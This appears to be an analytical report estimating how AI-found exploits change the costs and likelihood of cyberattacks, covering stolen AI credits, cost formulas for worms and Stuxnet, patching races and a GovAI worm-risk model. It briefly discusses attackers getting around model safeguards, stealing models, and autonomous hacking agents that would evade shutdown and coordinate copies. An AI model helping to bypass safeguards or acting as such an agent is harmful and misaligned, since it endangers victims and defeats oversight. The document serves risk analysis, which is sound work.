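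Someone who stole an access key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used about $600,000 worth of its model credits in three weeks. That figure is the credits' commercial value, as a model developer had given them to METR for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. At list prices, $600,000 would pay for 30 searches like the one on OpenBSD.

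These figures measure what thieves consumed, not what an attack needs, but they show that a model's list price can greatly overstate what a criminal pays for it. A buyer of the $60 access could run a search with a list price of $20,000 for 0.3 percent of that price, if the access lasted long enough. The victim may notice the charges and cut it off. The model's safeguards also usually still apply to a stolen key, so the buyer would have to get around them.

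Infrastructure has no comparable recent price. Neither Anthropic nor Google has given a cost for the servers used in the attacks described above. Older estimates, such as the one for APT1's network, cover large state groups and are of little use for estimating what a criminal with a few rented machines would spend.

The cost of staying undetected depends on the attacker's aim. According to Mandiant, the median time from break-in to detection was 122 days in espionage cases and seven days when the attackers announced themselves, often with a ransom note. If one operator spends 20 hours a week on an intrusion at $91 an hour, 122 days cost about $31,700 and seven days cost $1,820. Agents could do some of this work, but a busy agent is easier to notice. The sustained activity of the 2025 espionage campaign eventually led to its detection, and the group lost its accounts.

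Supervision costs little per task if one person can watch many agents. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". In Anthropic's examples, supervision took 3 to 6 percent of working time. At that rate, one person could supervise roughly 18 to 30 tasks at once, so each hour of the supervisor's time would cost $3 to $5 per task. This estimate assumes that agents never need approval at the same time and that the supervisor can spot a false result in a few minutes.

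Google's exploit_agent ran without supervision, but it attacked websites in bulk, so failing at many of them mattered little. Running a long operation against a well-defended network would be harder. An agent doing that alone would also have to set up servers, obtain money and computing power, coordinate its copies and avoid being shut down. A 2026 forecast suggests that such agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if AI abilities in software and hacking keep doubling every seven or eight months. Faster progress would bring the date forward. Operators could keep doing some of these jobs themselves, which would make the agent easier to build but give investigators more ways to trace the operators.

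Collecting money from victims is a separate expense. Mandiant found attempts to make money in 30 percent of its 2025 investigations, and about three-quarters of those involved extortion. There seem to be no good public estimates of what it costs to negotiate and launder a ransom, but that cost could easily exceed the AI bill. If launderers keep 20 percent of a $500,000 ransom, the attacker pays them $100,000, five times the cost of the OpenBSD search. That fee depends on the size of the ransom, so cheaper exploits don't reduce it.

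### Missing attacks

Investigators can describe only the attacks that someone noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day counts may not include all exploitation and can change as old cases come to light. In Mandiant's investigations, only 52 percent of organisations found the intrusion themselves, while 34 percent heard about it from an outside body and 14 percent from the attacker. Attackers who stay quiet and never send a ransom note are therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

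AI's part in an attack can also go unnoticed. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with any provider. Public vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws that AI found.

The known AI attacks may therefore be noisier and clumsier than the undetected ones. Suppose attackers carry out 50 noisy AI attacks and 50 quiet ones, and investigators detect 60 percent of the noisy ones and 10 percent of the quiet ones. They would know of 30 noisy attacks and 5 quiet ones, so 86 percent of the known attacks would be noisy, compared with half of all attacks. The undetected attacks could have cost more if the attackers took greater care, or less if they logged in with a stolen password and didn't need an exploit.

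Failed attempts are also missing from the record, which makes the cost per success hard to estimate. If investigators know of five break-ins but not whether the attacker tried 30 targets or 3,000, their estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Anthropic could count both the targets and the successes in the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its model.

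## Models of how cheaper exploits change the cost and number of attacks

A simple model of how cheaper exploits affect a campaign needs only its total cost (C), the share of it that goes on exploits (s), and how many times cheaper exploits become (k):

new campaign cost = C × (1 − s + s/k)

For example, if exploits make up 40 percent of the cost of a $100,000 campaign and their price falls to a tenth, the campaign costs $100,000 × (0.6 + 0.04), or $64,000. Even if exploits were free, the campaign would still cost $60,000. This floor, C × (1 − s), is the cost of everything that hasn't become cheaper. For an attacker who gets in with a stolen password, s is zero and the campaign costs as much as before.

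### A worm and a sabotage operation

The share of the budget spent on exploits varies greatly, as two examples show. Suppose an attacker buys an exploit like EternalBlue and builds a worm like WannaCry around it. The table uses the middle estimates for both. The last column assumes AI also does the rest of the skilled work for a tenth of the price.

| Part of the budget | Original cost | Cheaper exploit | Cheaper exploit and labour |
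|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $546,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 12 person-months of other work | $182,000 | $182,000 | $18,200 |
| Payload | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $729,000 | $203,000 | $39,200 |
| Saving | – | 72% | 95% |

The exploit makes up 75 percent of the original budget, so cheaper exploits alone can't cut the budget by more than that. Another tenfold fall in the exploit's price would take only $18,000 off the remaining $203,000.

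The $20,000 is the upper limit on what Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD, and that search found no flaw that would let a worm take over machines. An elite exploit may well cost more. If one cost $100,000, the worm would cost $283,000, still 61 percent less than before.

Under RAND's attacker budgets, however, the fall in cost from $729,000 to $203,000 does not make attacks affordable to any new class of attacker. A ten-person group with $1 million could already afford the higher cost, and an individual professional with $10,000 still could not afford the lower one, or even $39,200. To fit the individual's budget with a $2,000 exploit and a $1,000 payload, the other work would have to cost no more than $7,000, a 26th of the original $182,000.

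Individuals also have limited time. RAND's individual professional works for several weeks, but the rest of the worm takes 12 person-months to build. AI would have to make that work about ten times faster for one person to finish in time.

Results near a budget limit also depend on details such as inflation. With labour converted from 2012 to 2026 dollars, the original worm costs about $1.02 million, just over the ten-person group's budget, and the version with the cheaper exploit costs about $276,000. The cheaper exploit now appears to let hundreds more groups afford the attack, but only because of the inflation adjustment.

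Stuxnet is at the other extreme. If the operation cost $1 billion and used four exploits worth $10 million each, exploits made up 4 percent of the cost, and free exploits would have reduced it to $960 million. Halstead and Righetti cite some sources that put the number of exploits at six or seven, but even seven would make up only 7 percent. The $10 million figure is also high, because it is an estimate of market value rather than development cost.

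AI could save more on such an operation by doing other work. If a is the share of the budget that pays for this work, and AI makes it m times cheaper, the formula becomes:

new campaign cost = C × (1 − s − a + s/k + a/m)

If 30 percent of Stuxnet's budget paid for analysis, planning and testing that AI could do for a tenth of the price, using AI would save $270 million, nearly seven times as much as free exploits would save. With both savings, the operation would still cost $690 million, which only about five states could afford. The 30 percent is a guess, and AI couldn't replace the mock centrifuges or the person who carried the malware into the plant.

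In both versions of the formula, the remaining costs stay the same when exploits get cheaper, but in practice they may change. For example, if a cheap exploit works half as often as an expensive one, the attacker needs twice as many deliveries per success.

### Reuse across targets

When an attacker uses an exploit against more targets, the exploit makes up a smaller share of the budget, so a cheaper one cuts total spending by a smaller percentage. In the next table, the price of an exploit falls from $60,000 to $2,000, and each target costs another $3,000 for delivery and the work inside the network.

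| Targets | Exploit's original share of the budget | Original cost per target | New cost per target | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $63,000 | $5,000 | 92% |
| 20 | 50% | $6,000 | $3,100 | 48% |
| 300 | 6% | $3,200 | $3,007 | 6% |

Cheaper exploits save the most per target for attackers with few targets. A group that already attacks hundreds of companies with the same exploit would save little on each one.

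The number of attacks could still rise steeply, because some targets become profitable for the first time. An attacker who earns $5,000 from each target and spends $3,000 on delivery and work inside the network keeps $2,000. That attacker needs 30 victims to recover the price of a $60,000 exploit, but only one to recover the price of a $2,000 exploit. Software that only ten companies use would therefore become profitable to attack if the exploit price fell from $60,000 to $2,000.

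A worm is the extreme case of exploit reuse. WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines, so the full $729,000 budget comes to about $3 per machine, or 88 cents with the cheaper exploit. Both figures are tiny compared with the damage, so the cost per machine would hardly deter anyone. The obstacle is having the skill and money to build the worm.

### Defenders with the same models

Patches reduce the number of machines an exploit can reach, which raises the attacker's cost per victim. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. They think 90 percent of patches for widely used software are now installed within two weeks to three months, though recent data are sparse.

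Suppose the same share of the remaining unpatched machines is patched each day, and 90 percent of all machines are patched after 30 days. An attacker who needs 14 days to turn the patch into an exploit can reach 34 percent of the machines, while one who needs one day can reach 93 percent. Even if both exploits cost the same to write, the faster attacker pays about a third as much per machine.

If 90 percent of users instead install the patch within a week, the slower attacker can reach only 1 percent of machines, but the faster one can still reach 72 percent. Quicker patching would therefore hinder attackers who work by hand much more than it would hinder those with capable AI.

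In *Who Pays?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow reports that the time from a flaw's disclosure to its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. If these figures group flaws by year of disclosure, they exaggerate the fall, because no flaw disclosed in 2026 can yet have gone two years before being exploited. But attackers do exploit some flaws within days.

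For zero-days, defenders can raise the attacker's cost by finding the same flaw first. If they find and fix a share r of the flaws before the attacker can use them, the formula is:

expected cost per usable exploit = cost per exploit / (1 − r)

If an exploit costs $20,000 and defenders fix half of the flaws before attackers can use them, the cost per usable exploit doubles to $40,000. Defenders would have to fix 96 percent of the flaws in time to raise it back to $546,000.

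Defenders are finding more flaws. According to Surnow, Anthropic reports that large technology companies using its Mythos models find zero-days five to ten times as fast as before. But r includes only flaws that defenders both find and fix, and by November maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

The value of r also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti see some reason to expect more overlap as both sides automate their searches, but differences in models, prompts and scaffolds could reduce it. If attackers looked for flaws in code that defenders hadn't searched, r would be close to zero however many flaws defenders fixed elsewhere.

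Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to increase the risk of worms for up to about three months, because AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits and patches more than it speeds up installing patches. Software makers can use AI to find flaws before they release a product, so defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. The long-term effect is unclear.

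Organisations won't benefit equally. Surnow expects that smaller firms may not be able to afford the tokens and staff needed to use such models, even if they get access. Their software suppliers can fix flaws, but the firms still have to install the patches. The cost of an attack may therefore rise for well-defended targets and fall for everyone else.

### GovAI's model of worm attacks

Estimating the number of attacks also requires knowing who would carry them out. Halstead and Righetti model this for worms that encrypt or wipe data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. For each of their five attacker classes, they estimate the chance that its members could build such a worm within a year, and the chance that at least one of them would release it if able. They then combine the classes:

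chance of an attack by one class (p) = capability × willingness

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack

The model covers only the first major attack, which could prompt better defences or inspire imitators and so change the odds of another.

Capability includes both developing an elite exploit and building the rest of the worm. The earlier estimates for developing the exploit range from zero for hobbyists to about 95 percent for the most capable states. The table shows the median estimates for building the rest of the worm and for willingness.

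| Attacker | Rest of worm: authors | Rest of worm: experts | Rest of worm: superforecasters | Willing: authors | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 8% | 0% | 7% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten | 33% | 5% | 50% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 100% | 55% | 95% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
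| State team of 1,000 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Multiplying the paper's medians gives about a 4 percent chance of an attack per year, nearly all of it from states. The paper's count of two attacks between 2009 and 2025 gives a historical rate of about 13 percent a year. However, both attackers used leaked exploits, while the model is about whether attackers can develop their own.

Halstead and Righetti base their damage range on their estimates of $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. They think that in the worst case, WannaCry without a kill switch or NotPetya spreading worldwide could have caused around $100 billion in damage in 2017. Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's range from $85 billion to $193 billion. Because defences have improved since 2017, Halstead and Righetti take $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.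 Their lower limit is $10 billion where they derive the range but $1 billion where they run the model.

They then ask what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Anyone can download the model, it has no safeguards, and the main calculation assumes no benefit to defenders. The expected damage from the first attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with 90 percent confidence intervals that span a factor of 10 to 100.

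Under the paper's median estimates, the chance of an attack depends heavily on whether hackers can build the rest of the worm. If only the individual professionals' chance of developing an elite exploit rises, to 25 percent, the yearly chance of an attack goes from 4.2 to 5.8 percent. The increase is small because only 8 percent of these hackers could build the rest of the worm. If AI raised that share to 50 percent as well, the yearly chance would be 14 percent. The full model also lets the other classes become more capable.

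Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents directly about the overall risk. The experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold in the AI scenario, to 41 percent, and the superforecasters' tripled to 15 percent. Even if every such worm caused only $10 billion in damage, these increases would add about $2.9 billion and $1 billion a year, respectively, to expected damage, which is consistent with the model.

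The respondents' estimates of total damage are harder to believe. Between the two scenarios, the experts' median estimate rose from $15 billion to $67 billion a year, and the superforecasters' from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. The ratios, 4.5 and 3.3, may still be informative, since a respondent who overestimates the danger in both scenarios can get the ratio right.

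The survey was small, with 21 respondents in its first wave, in July and August 2025, and 17 in its second, in December and January. Only four of the 17 were experts, so one different answer could move the experts' median substantially. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Agreement between the model and the direct estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people supplied both.

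The model also lacks a separate term for the number of attackers in each class, which Halstead and Righetti think they should perhaps have included. If 2 percent of professionals have a skill, the model treats this as a 2 percent chance that all of them have it. But an 85 percent chance that at least one professional is willing implies about 1.9 willing people on average. If each has a 2 percent chance of having both skills, the chance of an attack is 3.7 percent, compared with 1.7 percent in the model. With the superforecasters' figures, the chance is 7.7 percent instead of 1.7 percent. The model may therefore understate the risk from large classes of attackers.

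Most respondents thought the risk would be lower if developers kept the model on their own servers with safeguards, or gave defenders four months of access before releasing it to everyone. They disagreed widely about how much lower. Many expected safeguards to hinder individuals more than skilled groups, who could get around them or steal the model.

According to the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but the main text gives dates a year later. All the forecasts predate Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti say the dates now look conservative. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already reach that level. Newer models have done better on exploit tests, but nobody has published the study the scenario describes, in which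 moderately skilled hackers spend three months trying to develop elite exploits with AI.

### From affordable to likely

An attacker who can afford a worm may have no reason to release it. Halstead and Righetti are most confident that some individuals would release a destructive worm, partly because there are so many individuals. Among a million hobbyists, at least one would almost certainly do so if able. Individuals also probably released eight of the 17 major worms in their dataset, all eight by 2004. But only two of those eight damaged data. The others mostly clogged networks, sent spam or disabled security software, so they are weaker evidence that individuals would choose to destroy data.

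Criminal groups have reasons to avoid worms. Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected about 10 million machines and drew so much attention that the Ukrainian group behind it never used it for a major attack. A worm can also hit victims in the country that shelters the group, and negotiating with thousands of small victims costs more than negotiating with a few large ones.

These are the groups the $203,000 worm would help, and the ones for which estimates of willingness vary most. Suppose AI gave ten-person teams a 50 percent chance of developing an elite exploit. Their yearly chance of an attack would be 0.7 percent using the authors' medians for the rest of the worm and for willingness, 1.5 percent using the experts' medians and 22.5 percent using the superforecasters'. This range makes it hard to predict how many attacks cheaper exploits would cause, even if the exploits' cost were known exactly.

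North Korea's record suggests that targeted theft pays better than releasing worms. WannaCry brought in about $250,000, whereas North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. A cheaper worm wouldn't change that comparison much. Other states that release worms risk diplomatic retaliation and damage to their own companies. NotPetya hit Russian firms, and Russia isn't known to have released a similar worm since.

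However, cheap exploits could make states more willing to use them. When a state uses an exploit in a worm, the victims discover the flaw, and the exploit soon becomes useless for espionage. This may be why North Korea and Russia used leaked exploits, which were about to become useless anyway. A state gives up much less by using an exploit that costs $20,000 to replace than by using one worth $10 million. The model's formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that states' willingness stays the same when AI makes exploits easier to develop.

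The other obstacle is building the rest of the worm. No individual or criminal group matched WannaCry with the leaked NSA exploits, but they had only about three months before most users had installed the patch, so their failure doesn't show that they couldn't have done it in a year.

Some earlier worms took little work. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, and two person-months for Sasser in 2004. At the EternalBlue rate, that labour would cost about $7,000 and $30,000. But in the same research, the average effort behind malware rose from about one person-month to ten between 2000 and 2018. Modern security software can also detect a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of others, so a worm today would need to be more sophisticated than WannaCry.

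AI may lower this obstacle along with the first, since Halstead and Righetti point out that writing exploits and writing worms both draw on general programming ability. That makes the $39,200 worm a more plausible scenario than the $203,000 one once AI can develop elite exploits. Attackers might also avoid needing an elite exploit by combining several weaker ones or by using an AI-driven worm that adapts to the defences it meets. The model leaves out these worms, which could become affordable sooner.
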